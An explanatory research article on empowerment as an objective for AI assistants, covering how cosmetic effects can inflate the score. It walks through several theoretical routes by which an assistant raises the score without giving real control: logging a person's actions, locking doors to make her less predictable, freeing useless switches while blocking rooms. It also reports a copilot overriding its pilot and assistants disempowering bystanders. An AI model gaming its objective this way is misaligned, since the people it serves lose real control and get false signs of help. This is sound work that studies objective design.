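# State Representations in Empowerment Measures and the Problem of Cosmetic Effects

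## Empowerment and the variables it is measured over

Empowerment measures how much control an agent, such as an animal, robot, program or person, has over what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and is expressed in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general measure for living things and machines. They wanted one quantity common to goods as different as sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account, and they found it in the options each of these opens up.

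Researchers have recently trained AI assistants to increase the empowerment of the person they help. Computing empowerment requires first choosing which features of the world count as outcomes, and that choice can change which situations look empowering.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Picture a person with two buttons and a small light. The left button turns the light red and the right one turns it green. If she presses each button half the time, an observer who sees only the light learns which of two equally likely buttons she pressed. That is one bit. Mutual information is the general form of this quantity: how many bits, on average, one variable tells about another. For an input X and an output Y,

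I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ ( p(y|x) / p(y) ) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the light before anyone knows the button, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

If a wiring fault makes both buttons turn the light red, the mutual information falls to zero, although she still has two buttons to press. If the wiring works but she presses left nine times in ten, the light carries only 0.47 bits about her choice, because the observer could usually have guessed it.

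In that last case only her habits changed. Channel capacity removes habits from the calculation. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution achieves:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

When the buttons work, the capacity is one bit, no matter which button she tends to press. If one press in ten lights the wrong colour, the capacity drops to 0.53 bits.

### Empowerment as a capacity

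Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put the agent's actions at the input end of the channel and a later sensor reading at the output end. Write A for a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S for the sensor reading n steps later. Empowerment is then

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the field, shows that in a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings it can reach. With noise, a standard iterative procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) works out the case without noise for an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or wait. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but these end in only 61 different cells. Sequences that end in the same cell count only once,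 so the agent's five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

Walls make the score depend on where the agent stands. In a ten-by-ten maze from the same paper, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cell, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open one, where it can reach 46.

### Inputs, horizons and behaviour

Later researchers have varied almost every part of the formula, including the input. The simplest input is a single action, and *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) calls the information between one action and a later state "action empowerment". The 2005 definition uses whole sequences of actions, which the agent fixes in advance and carries out without looking. People look and adjust as they go, so *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses skills, which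 are behaviours that can react to events along the way. Each skill has its own code, and the code serves as the input. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) keeps actions as the input but lets each one depend on everything that has happened so far. The resulting capacity is never smaller than the capacity for fixed sequences, because those sequences are among the behaviours it ranges over.

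Empowerment also depends on the horizon, the number of steps the agent can take. With one step, it depends only on whether there is a wall next to the agent. With very many steps, the agent can get anywhere from anywhere, so every place scores alike. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found that the map of their grid world was mostly uniform at 32 steps, so they summed the capacities for many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones. Another solution is to choose the stopping time at random, so that the outcome k steps ahead has probability (1−γ)γᵏ⁻¹, where γ is just below one. With γ = 0.99, the average stopping time is 100 steps.

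Empowerment measures also differ in the behaviour they assume. Potential empowerment is the most information a person's actions could carry, and effective empowerment is the information they carry given how she actually behaves. The woman who presses left nine times in ten has one bit of potential empowerment and 0.47 bits of effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. Climbing to a peak and staying there keeps many trails available, so potential empowerment is high. When the hiker uses those options by setting off down one trail or another, effective empowerment measures how much the choice of trail determines where the hiker ends up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the behaviour that maximizes potential empowerment is used to score a state, not to predict what the person will do.

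### Why give an assistant this objective

Assistants are usually built to infer what a person is trying to do and then help with it. This can fail if there are many candidate goals, or if the true goal is not among them. In a small simulation, *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested helping without inferring the goal. Four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal.

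When an assistant that inferred goals had two candidates and one was right, the person succeeded in every trial, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 50% when every cell was a candidate, and to 55% when the true goal was missing from a list of two. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the goal, the person stopped beside it, and the assistant got no further evidence about what the person wanted. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average. The case for empowerment is therefore strongest where goals are hard to guess, since inference was faster when the list of candidates was short and correct.

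*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) applied the idea to larger settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, using the human's effective empowerment as the assistant's objective. It chose the effective form partly because the assistant can sample only from the way people currently behave. The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon and if every state is reachable, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward the human achieves. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all the states.

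Researchers have since applied the approach to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretch of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The training did not require a statement of what the programmer intended. Participants in an 18-person study preferred the assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which studies harm to bystanders, describes a similar appeal in having an assistant help a person reach as many future states as possible without inferring their goals.

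### The outcome variable

Counting "as many future states as possible" requires a rule for when two states are different. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right lead to the same state if only the visible page is recorded, but to different states if the hand used is recorded too. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv recognized this from the start. For their own purposes, they counted only what the agent itself perceives, but they noted that the measured output could be any function of what happens after the actions, including a series of readings or the agent's memory.

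Whatever stands at that end is the outcome variable. It differs a good deal from one version of empowerment to the next:

| Version | Input | When the outcome occurs | Form | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | Sequence of actions | After n steps | Potential | The agent's sensor reading |
| Du and colleagues, grid test | Sequence of actions | At a fixed horizon | Potential | Positions of the person and the blocks |
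| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | One human action | At a random time | Effective | Joint state of human and assistant |
| Ji and colleagues | Skill | At a random time | Both | The state |
| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | Actions that can react to events | Throughout a fixed window | Potential | The whole series of states |

In the original setting, the agent's body supplied the sensor. An assistant's designer has to choose the outcome variable for the person, or leave the choice to an encoder, a trained network that compresses the state. The chosen variable may have little to do with what the person perceives. For example, if it is the joint state of the human and the assistant, a change in the assistant's position counts as an outcome of the human's action.

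The linear case makes the choice easy to see. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write the future state as a list of numbers X and the outcome variable as Y = CX. The matrix C, which they call the sensor, selects the components the agent seeks to control. If C is the identity matrix I, the outcome variable is the full state. They then approximate the effect of small actions by a matrix F, which records how far each action shifts each component of the state, and add sensor noise with covariance N. Empowerment becomes

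E ≈ max over Σ of ½ ln det( C F Σ Fᵀ Cᵀ + N ) − ½ ln det N,

where Σ describes how the agent varies its actions, within a limit on their total strength. (The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats; dividing by ln 2 turns it into bits.) The actions enter only through the product CF. If C leaves out a component, no amount of influence over that component raises the score.

A toy example shows how much the choice of variables can matter. In a room of three by three cells, a person can walk to a neighbouring cell or stay put at each step. One corner has a control panel for a lamp with four colours. A person in that corner can switch the lamp to any of the other three colours instead of walking. The state is X = (column, row, colour), and there is no noise, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

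| Where the person stands | C selects position | C = I, position and colour | C selects colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 outcomes, 2.00 bits | 4 outcomes, 2.00 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
| Corner without the panel | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
| Corner with the panel | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 6 outcomes, 2.58 bits | 4 outcomes, 2.00 bits |

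The room, the lamp and the person's abilities are the same in every column. The centre scores highest and the panel corner ties for last when only position is measured, but the panel corner scores highest when colour is included. An assistant maximizing the position-only score would therefore help the person towards the middle of the room, while one maximizing the score that includes colour would help her towards the lamp.

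Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv found the same effect in 2005 when they put a pushable box on their endless grid. If the sensor measures only the agent's position, the score is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. If it also measures the box's position, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. The agent has the same abilities in both cases, but some routes to the same cell now count as different because they leave the box in different places.

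The choice of variables also affects what trained agents learn to do. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When they computed empowerment over all 42 variables of the scene, including joint angles, the robot learned to go to the central area. When they computed it over the ball's position alone, the robot went to the ball. They restricted the variables because an agent may otherwise score well by "perturbing controllable but meaningless variables".

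Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment cannot distinguish between places if the sensor reading includes a record of every past action. Each action sequence then leads to a different reading, so all 3,125 five-step sequences on the endless grid would count separately, and the score would be 11.6 bits in every cell, with or without the box. Coarse readings can also distort the score. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. It seems to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, because from 1.5 it can land on either side of the rounding boundary, although the line itself is the same everywhere.

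### Cosmetic effects

A cosmetic effect is a change in the outcome variable that an action reliably produces but that doesn't affect anything the person could want from the situation. For someone who only needs to cross the room, a change in the lamp's colour is probably cosmetic. Renaming a variable in a computer program is probably cosmetic too, if the outcome variable is the program's text and nobody will ever read it. Random changes in the lamp's colour would not count, because the person's actions would carry no information about them.

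Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv already gave an example in 2005, an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. They did not regard this as a defect. They thought the main advantage of information theory was that the measure did not depend on the "meaning" of actions or states. This property is more awkward for an assistant, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn of assistants that offer people influence over "goal-irrelevant degrees of freedom".

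Which effects are cosmetic depends on what the person could want, as well as on physics. The lamp's colour matters to a photographer, and to someone who has agreed with a neighbour that green means "come over". Judging what a person could want requires less than knowing what she wants now. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its measure of human power on possible goals, on the ground that actual ones change and are hard to identify. But this still requires an assumption about goals, even for an assistant that never infers one. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes an extreme assumption, that a person's rewards are equally likely to fall on any state. She might then care about any difference between states, so no effect is cosmetic.

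## Why a trivial difference counts as much as an important one

An effect that everyone agrees is cosmetic can add as much to the score as one that matters. The formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, and outcomes appear in it only as indices that distinguish the terms of the sum. Two buttons that turn a light red or green therefore carry one bit, the same as two buttons that lock or unlock the only exit from a burning building.

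### Relabelling the outcomes

Let g be a one-to-one function, which gives every outcome a new name and never gives two outcomes the same name. Then p(g(y)|a) = p(y|a) and p(g(y)) = p(y), so every term of the sum keeps its value and

I(A; g(Y)) = I(A; Y).

Since this holds for every way of choosing actions, the channel capacity also stays the same. For continuous outcomes the densities change, but *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a short proof that the stretching factors cancel inside the logarithm if the map is smooth. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves the result for any continuous one-to-one map. Stretching, bending or squeezing the space of outcomes doesn't change the score as long as no two outcomes merge, so the score depends only on whether outcomes can be told apart, regardless of how much they differ.

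Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, illustrate this with a keyboard. If someone shuffles the keys at random, each key still types a different character, so a keypress carries as much information about the next character as before, but the new layout is much harder to use. To capture this difference, they add a second quantity, the information that the current situation carries about the user's commands. They assume that people press keys more erratically when a layout confuses them.

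In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of two goals, and an interface delivers the one she is pursuing 90% of the time. Otherwise, it fails in the same way for both goals. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If the interface swaps the two results and she keeps acting as before, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she wants.

Relabelling is harmful when the labels already mean something to the person and she cannot easily relearn them. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, a robot that invents codes for its own skills loses nothing when the codes change places. A typist who has memorized the shuffled keyboard can also still write anything she could before.

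There is also a case for counting options without weighing them when every option matters. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares empowerment to mobility, the number of moves open to a player, which is a powerful rule of thumb in the board game Othello even though it does not rate the moves. Every legal move in Othello affects the game, but many of the things a person can change in a house or a computer program affect nothing she cares about.

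*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as a combination of how controllable and how varied the outcomes are. Variety here means entropy, which depends on how many outcomes there are and how evenly they occur, so four shades of grey are as varied as four continents if all are equally likely. Salge and colleagues make a similar point about a procedure that shortens long calculations by keeping only the most informative action sequences. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells are as good as two that end far apart.

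Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that a grid cell with four exits gives an agent 2 bits of empowerment. A switch with sixteen settings would give it 4. Belikov expects that an agent rewarded for empowerment could get stuck flipping such a switch, and doubts that any change to the agent would prevent this. Belikov instead proposes limiting the agent's energy, so that it has to leave the switch to recharge. This changes the agent's circumstances, but the switch still gives it 4 bits.

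### Splitting the score in two

Suppose a designer can divide the outcome variable into X, the variables that matter, and C, the cosmetic ones. The chain rule for mutual information then splits the score:

I(A; X, C) = I(A; X) + I(A; C | X).

The entropy, or uncertainty, of X and C together is the uncertainty about X plus the uncertainty about C that remains once X is known. The same is true once the action is known, and subtracting this second equation from the first gives the chain rule.

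The first term is the information that the important variables carry about the action. The second is the information that the cosmetic variables add for an observer who already knows the important ones. The second term is never negative, so including more variables cannot lower the score. It is zero if C only repeats X, as when a lamp lights whenever a door is open, or if C varies purely by chance.

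Two hypothetical rooms have four buttons each. In the first, the buttons control a door and the colour of an indicator light. In the second, each button takes the person who presses it to a different room.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | Door open, light red | Kitchen |
| Button 2 | Door open, light green | Workshop |
| Button 3 | Door closed, light red | Library |
| Button 4 | Door closed, light green | Garden room |
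| Score with every variable included | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Score with the colour left out | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With every variable included, each room has four distinguishable outcomes, so both score two bits. In the first room, one bit comes from the door, I(A; X) = 1, and one from the colour, I(A; C | X) = 1. If the colour is left out, buttons 1 and 2 have the same outcome, as do buttons 3 and 4, so the score falls to one bit. The second room still scores two bits because its buttons have no cosmetic effects.

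The total does not show which bit came from the door. The chain rule also works in the other order, as I(A; C) + I(A; X | C), which here is again 1 + 1. Someone has to decide beforehand which variables are X and which are C.

With more colours, the first room would score higher. Eight buttons, one for each combination of two door positions and four colours, would score 3 bits, against 2 bits for the four destinations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this margin has no upper limit for a board of switches irrelevant to all of the person's goals.

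A cosmetic effect can also count for more than an important one if it is more reliable. If the door in the first room moves the wrong way one time in ten, it is worth only 0.53 bits, while the light, which always works, is still worth a full bit. Important things are often harder to control than trivial ones, so this could happen quite often in practice.

The chain rule does remove one kind of irrelevant variable without anyone having to judge what matters. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) divides the state into two parts, x and e, where e develops on its own whatever the agent does. It proves that an agent can reach the full capacity by considering x alone. Leaves blowing outside the window would therefore drop out of the calculation, but the colour of the indicator light would stay in because the buttons control it.

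### Small effects and precise sensors

Many outcomes, such as the position of a boat, vary continuously. Suppose a person pushes a lever with strength A, and the outcome is

Y = kA + noise,

where k is how far one unit of push moves the outcome, and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with variance σ². Some limit on the pushes is necessary, since otherwise she could overcome any noise by pushing harder. The usual limit is that the average of A² may not exceed P.

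Under this limit, the most informative pushes also follow a bell curve. The outcome then has variance k²P + σ², of which σ² remains for someone who knows the push. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe·v), and subtracting the second entropy from the first gives the capacity:

C = ½ log₂(1 + k²P/σ²).

Capacity depends on the size of the effect, k, and the size of the noise, σ, only through their ratio. If a typical push moves a boat by one metre and the sensor is accurate to about ten centimetres, k²P/σ² is 100 and the capacity is 3.33 bits. The capacity is the same if the push moves a pointer on a dial by one millimetre and the sensor is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, because the effect and the noise are both a thousand times smaller.

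The score reflects the relative size of two effects only when both are subject to the same noise. Improving the pointer's sensor tenfold would raise its score to 6.64 bits, about twice the boat's. With the boat's coarse sensor, the pointer would score less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Measured scores may deviate from this because researchers often have to estimate mutual information from a limited number of samples. Carrara and Ernst (2019), in *On the Estimation of Mutual Information*, warn that an estimator may not share the invariance of the quantity it estimates, so merely rescaling the data can change the estimate. An estimator might therefore miss a tiny cosmetic effect that the exact formula would count in full, but this is not a reliable safeguard, since a better estimator would detect the effect.

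### Noise as a choice of resolution

As σ shrinks to zero, the capacity grows without limit. Salge and colleagues explain that a real number has endless digits, so a single action could send any amount of information if a person could set the number exactly and a sensor could read it exactly. Physical systems always have some noise, but a simulation may have none. Its score can then reach the logarithm of the number of available action sequences, a value Salge and colleagues call meaningless.

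This is why Shah and colleagues include sensor noise in their formula, and why Belikov recommends adding noise to observations or actions. Salge and colleagues describe the noise as introducing a "distance measure" for how hard it is to distinguish two actions. Outcomes much closer together than the noise level count as nearly the same, and outcomes much further apart count as different. Moving a pair even further apart adds almost nothing.

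An animal's own senses set the noise level, but in a simulation the designer picks a number.

In *C-STEP*, a method for steering robots safely, Daubt and Redder (2026) argue that the amount of noise hardly matters. They show that adding a little noise to a deterministic system shifts every state's score by the same constant. The rest of the score is the logarithm of the volume of states the agent can reach, so the same states score highest whatever the noise level. But this argument assumes the noise is too small to blur the set of reachable states, and coarser noise can change the order.

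Take two places where the person has the same total strength to spend. In one, a typical push on a lever moves a gate by ten centimetres. In the other, she divides her strength between two levers, each of which would move a small slider by three centimetres if it got all of it. The Gaussian formula gives:

| Sensor error | One lever, large effect | Two levers, small effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 3.33 bits | 2.46 bits |
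| 1 millimetre | 6.64 bits | 8.82 bits |

The gate is worth more than the sliders with the coarse sensor, but less with the fine one. Once the noise is small, each further tenfold reduction adds about 3.3 bits for every effect the person controls independently, however slight. At very fine resolution, many small effects therefore give higher empowerment than one large one. Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal for a simulated pendulum when they raised the power limit P. In the formula, a hundredfold increase in P is equivalent to a tenfold reduction in σ.

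Units also affect the score, because relabelling the outcomes leaves it unchanged only if the noise is rescaled with them. If a designer multiplies one variable by a thousand and then adds equal noise to all of them, the noise becomes a thousand times smaller relative to that variable, so differences in it are easier to detect. Choosing a noise level therefore includes deciding how many centimetres of door movement count as much as one shade of colour.

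### What an encoder can change

An encoder takes the outcome Y and produces a description f(Y). The data-processing inequality limits what this can do to the score:

I(A; f(Y)) ≤ I(A; Y).

The chain rule explains why. Since f(Y) is computed from Y, anyone who has Y learns nothing more from f(Y), and the information in the pair is just I(A; Y). Splitting the pair gives

I(A; Y) = I(A; f(Y)) + I(A; Y | f(Y)).

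The last term is the information about the action that the encoder discards, and it cannot be negative. The inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for the capacity. It holds even if the person reacted to events along the way, provided the encoder works on the finished outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that feedback complicates a related argument. A person's goal affects the world only through her actions, but those actions also respond to earlier states, so the plain inequality no longer limits how much the course of events can reveal about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues replace it with a version based on directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on what comes after them.

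For a continuous system without noise, I(A; Y) is infinite, so the limit doesn't constrain the score. An encoder that multiplies one variable by 1,000 before the designer adds noise can raise that variable's score by nearly 10 bits. The encoder adds no information about the actions, but more of the existing information survives the noise.

With a finite number of outcomes, the encoder can only select which information to keep. Suppose the encoder in the first room has a single output, which is either 0 or 1. It can encode either the door or the colour and drop the other. It can also output 1 for buttons 1 and 4 and 0 for the other two, which on its own reveals nothing about the door or the colour. All three encoders score exactly one bit.

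## How an assistant can raise the score without giving control

Cosmetic effects become a bigger problem once an assistant can create them, because making a light respond to a person is often easier than making a door respond.

### Recording the person's actions

An assistant could even raise the score just by writing down what the person does. This follows from the definition of effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, although the paper does not report an assistant doing it. For a human action A in state s, the score is I(A; S⁺ | s), where S⁺ is the state at a random later time. Mutual information is symmetric, so the score is also

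I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s).

The first term is how unpredictable the action is to someone who sees the current state. The second is the uncertainty about the action that remains once that observer has also seen the later state. It cannot be negative, so

I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s).

The score reaches this ceiling when the later state always shows which action the person took. An assistant could achieve this by helping her so well that each action leads to a different state. It could also record each action in a log. If the log is part of the measured state and nothing erases it, anyone can identify the action by comparing the later log with the earlier one, so H(A | S⁺, s) = 0.

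After that, real control adds nothing to the score for the logged actions. Let R be the log and X the rest of the later state. By the chain rule,

I(A; R, X | s) = I(A; R | s) + I(A; X | R, s) = H(A | s) + 0.

The last term is zero because the log already determines the action.

Suppose a person in a corridor pushes one of four locked doors, each with equal probability. Each door leads to a different room, and she stays in the corridor if the door she pushes does not open.

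| What the assistant does | Doors that open | Score for one push |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 bits |
| Unlocks the doors | All four | 2 bits |
| Unlocks the doors, but they jam one time in ten | All four, usually | 1.8 bits |
| Leaves the doors locked and logs each push | None | 2 bits |
| Unlocks the doors and logs each push | All four | 2 bits |

The log scores as high as four working doors and higher than four doors that sometimes jam. It also maximizes potential empowerment, as a record of every past action did on the endless grid.

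The assistant needs some way to find out what she did. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, it chooses its moves from the current state alone, so it could copy only actions that leave a visible trace. Alternatively, it could switch on something that records her actions, such as a program that stores every keystroke. If each entry takes one step to write, the log misses outcomes that fall on the next step. With an average stopping time of 100 steps, that is 1% of outcomes, so the score would still reach at least 99% of the ceiling.

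A log can also lower the ceiling for later actions. The log is part of the state, so H(A | s) is the uncertainty about her next action given everything already logged. If she always pushes the same door, an observer learns something new only from the first entry. Logging therefore raises the score most for people whose next action is hard to predict from their earlier ones.

The score for a logged action is H(A | s), so the assistant can raise it further only by making the person less predictable. It could do this by giving her several attractive options, but also by taking away the one she prefers. The proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* models people as choosing better actions more often and equally good actions equally often. Suppose that, when the doors are unlocked, she chooses the kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other three rooms at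 random. The entropy of her choice is then 0.63 bits. If the doors are locked, no push is better than any other, so she pushes all four equally often, and the entropy rises to 2 bits. With a log running, locking the doors therefore more than triples the score.

The paper's theorem linking effective empowerment to reward does not rule out an assistant raising the score without giving control, because its assumptions allow for a person who wants a new line in the log as much as a meal.

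### The switch board

With the log, useless and useful assistance can get the same score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, for potential empowerment, useless assistance can also score higher than useful assistance.

A person stands in a hall with N rooms around it and a board of m two-way switches. Entering each room is one of her possible goals, and once she enters a room she stays there. At each of T steps, she can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The assistant has two options:

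- It can free the switches and block the rooms, so that trying to enter a room has the same effect as waiting.
- It can open the rooms and freeze the switches, so that flipping a switch has the same effect as waiting.

The environment is deterministic, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different histories she can produce, where a history is the full sequence of states. Our example has four rooms, seven switches and three steps.

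If the switches are free, at each step she can flip one of the seven switches or leave the board alone, which gives her eight distinguishable actions. Comparing the board before and after a step shows which action she took, so different sequences of actions always produce different histories. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, and log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

If the rooms are open, a history depends only on which room she enters and when. Four rooms and three possible entry times give 12 histories, and staying in the hall throughout gives one more, so the capacity is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

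| | Switches free, rooms blocked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 512 | 13 |
| Capacity | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Probability of reaching a room she heads for | 0 | 1 |

An assistant maximizing capacity would therefore choose the switches, even though this leaves her unable to reach any of the four goals. If it opened the rooms, she could reach any of the goals in one step.

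In general, the two capacities are T log₂(m + 1) and log₂(NT + 1). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the first is larger whenever there are more switches than rooms, and that the gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added. Over several steps, the first can be larger even with fewer switches than rooms. With four rooms and three steps, a board of two switches gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 histories (4.75 bits), compared with 13 histories for the open rooms.

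Part of the gap comes from counting whole histories. If the measure counted only final states, the switches would score 6 bits, because the person can leave the board in any of the 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 settings with at most three switches flipped. The open rooms would give five final states, or 2.32 bits. The switches would still score higher, but a longer window could never raise their score above 7 bits, because seven switches have only 128 settings.

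An assistant has the same incentive to add options that a person could use in principle but would struggle to choose between. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* argues that a robot maximizing capacity would present people with as many options as possible, even if having so many led them to make more mistakes.

### When an assistant would provide both

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the assistant to free the switches or open the rooms, but not both. If it could do both, the person would have 512 histories in which she stays in the hall. She could also enter one of four rooms on the first step, after one step at the board, or after two. That adds 4 + 32 + 256 = 292 histories, for a total of 804 and a capacity of 9.65 bits. Freeing the switches alone gives 9 bits, so an assistant that maximized capacity and could do both without penalty would also open the rooms.

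The theorem therefore does not show that maximizing empowerment always takes away real control. It does show what the assistant gives up when it has to choose, and limited effort can force a choice too. Opening the rooms is worth 3.70 bits if the switches are frozen, but only 0.65 bits once the switches are free. The reward that Du and colleagues propose for assistants adds empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to other terms such as a penalty for collisions. Suppose those other terms make each change to the hall cost as much as one bit is worth:

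| What the assistant does | Capacity | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the rooms | 3.70 bits | 1 bit | 2.70 bits |
| Frees the switches | 9 bits | 1 bit | 8 bits |
| Does both | 9.65 bits | 2 bits | 7.65 bits |

The assistant would free the switches and stop there.

In the corridor, once the log is running, unlocking the doors doesn't raise the score any further. If the assistant incurs even a small penalty for unlocking them, it has a reason to leave them locked. With no penalty, it is indifferent between the two.

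Real control adds its full value to the score when the person can exercise it independently of the cosmetic effect. Suppose two buttons control a door, two others control a light, and the person can press one of each at the same time. The door then adds one bit whether or not the light works, and an assistant with time to get both working would do so. When a single action has both effects, real control can add less, because information about which action she took counts only once, even if both effects reveal it.

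Real control and the score can also conflict when scores are added up over time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at a single state and note that adding up the scores of all the states a person passes through could change the result. In the hall, doing so gives a worse result. Suppose the assistant frees the switches and opens the rooms, and the person walks straight into the room she wants. The first state scores 9.65 bits, but every later state scores zero because she can do nothing more inside. If the assistant blocks the rooms instead, she stays in the hall, where every state scores 9 bits. Over ten states the totals are 9.65 bits and 90 bits, so the assistant would block the rooms even though it could have opened them without penalty. If each room had its own working switch board, opening the rooms would again raise the total slightly.

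Something similar happened when Du and colleagues trained a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. They rewarded the copilot for successful landings and for the spread of positions the craft could end up in, a rough stand-in for empowerment. Giving the second reward a small weight helped. In a study with 20 people, the average landing rate was 33%, against 17% with a copilot trained without that reward. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which keeps many positions within reach, whereas landing ends the game. The craft's position is not cosmetic, so this failure differs from the one with the switch board, but the score still rose at the expense of what the pilot was trying to do.

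### Measuring what people actually do

Effective empowerment seems to solve the switch-board problem, because a person who wants to enter a room ignores the switches. If the rooms are blocked, she keeps trying the same door and nothing changes, so her actions carry no information. If the rooms are open, the room she enters shows which of four equally likely goals she had, which is 2 bits of information. An assistant maximizing effective empowerment would therefore open the rooms.

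This depends on her continuing to try the door. If she gives up and flips a random switch at each step, her actions carry 3 × log₂ 7 = 8.42 bits, compared with the 2 bits they would have carried if she had gone where she wanted. A person shut in a hall with nothing else to do might well play with the switches. The problem would not appear in training against a simulated person who never gives up.

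Even if the person is perfectly single-minded, a small change to the hall makes the measure fail. Suppose that trying to enter a blocked room turns on a lamp above its door, and the lamp stays on. She still cannot enter any room, but her attempt now lights one of four lamps, so her actions carry 2 bits. They would carry the same amount if the rooms were open, and less if the open doors sometimes jammed.

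She has no interest in the lamps, but they respond to something she does for another reason, so her indifference doesn't affect the score. Similarly, an assistant that files every request and carries out none could score as well as one that carries them all out, provided the files are part of the measured state. Goal revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' term for the information that events carry about a person's goal, would not detect the problem either, since the lamps reveal her goal perfectly.

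A designer could leave the lamps or files out of the outcome variable, but an assistant may be able to leave traces elsewhere. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the measured state includes the assistant itself. If the assistant walked to a different corner for each action the person took, its position would record that action until its next move. The paper warns about reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended, when an agent can restrict the information in its own observations, whereas the log and the lamps raise the score by adding information.

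### What trained assistants have done

There seems to be no published experiment in which a trained assistant raised a person's empowerment through cosmetic effects. The log and lamp examples follow from the definitions, and the switch board example is a theorem about an environment designed to illustrate the problem.

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* showed a mild preference for influence over usefulness. In one Overcooked kitchen, it learned to wait until its simulated human partner put an onion in an empty pot, then add another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. According to the paper, the assistant follows the human's lead because this increases the impact of the human's actions. The onions still went towards a meal, so the effect was not cosmetic, and the assistant did better than one acting at random in all three kitchens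 tested. In the kitchen with the two pots, the average reward was 8.4, against 6.0 for random actions.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* trained assistants to raise a user's effective empowerment in 400 small grid layouts. The assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what they could do. Some stood on the bystander's goal, and others built narrow passages out of boxes and stood in them. The paper reports no cosmetic effects, but the grids contained only the three agents, boxes, walls and goals, and the score covered only the next three steps. The grids therefore held little that was easy to control but useless, and three steps left little time to build up a record.

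The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained had even less opportunity to raise the score without giving control. Its training examples came from existing human data, so nothing rewarded it for finding new ways to make a programmer's keystrokes show up in a file.

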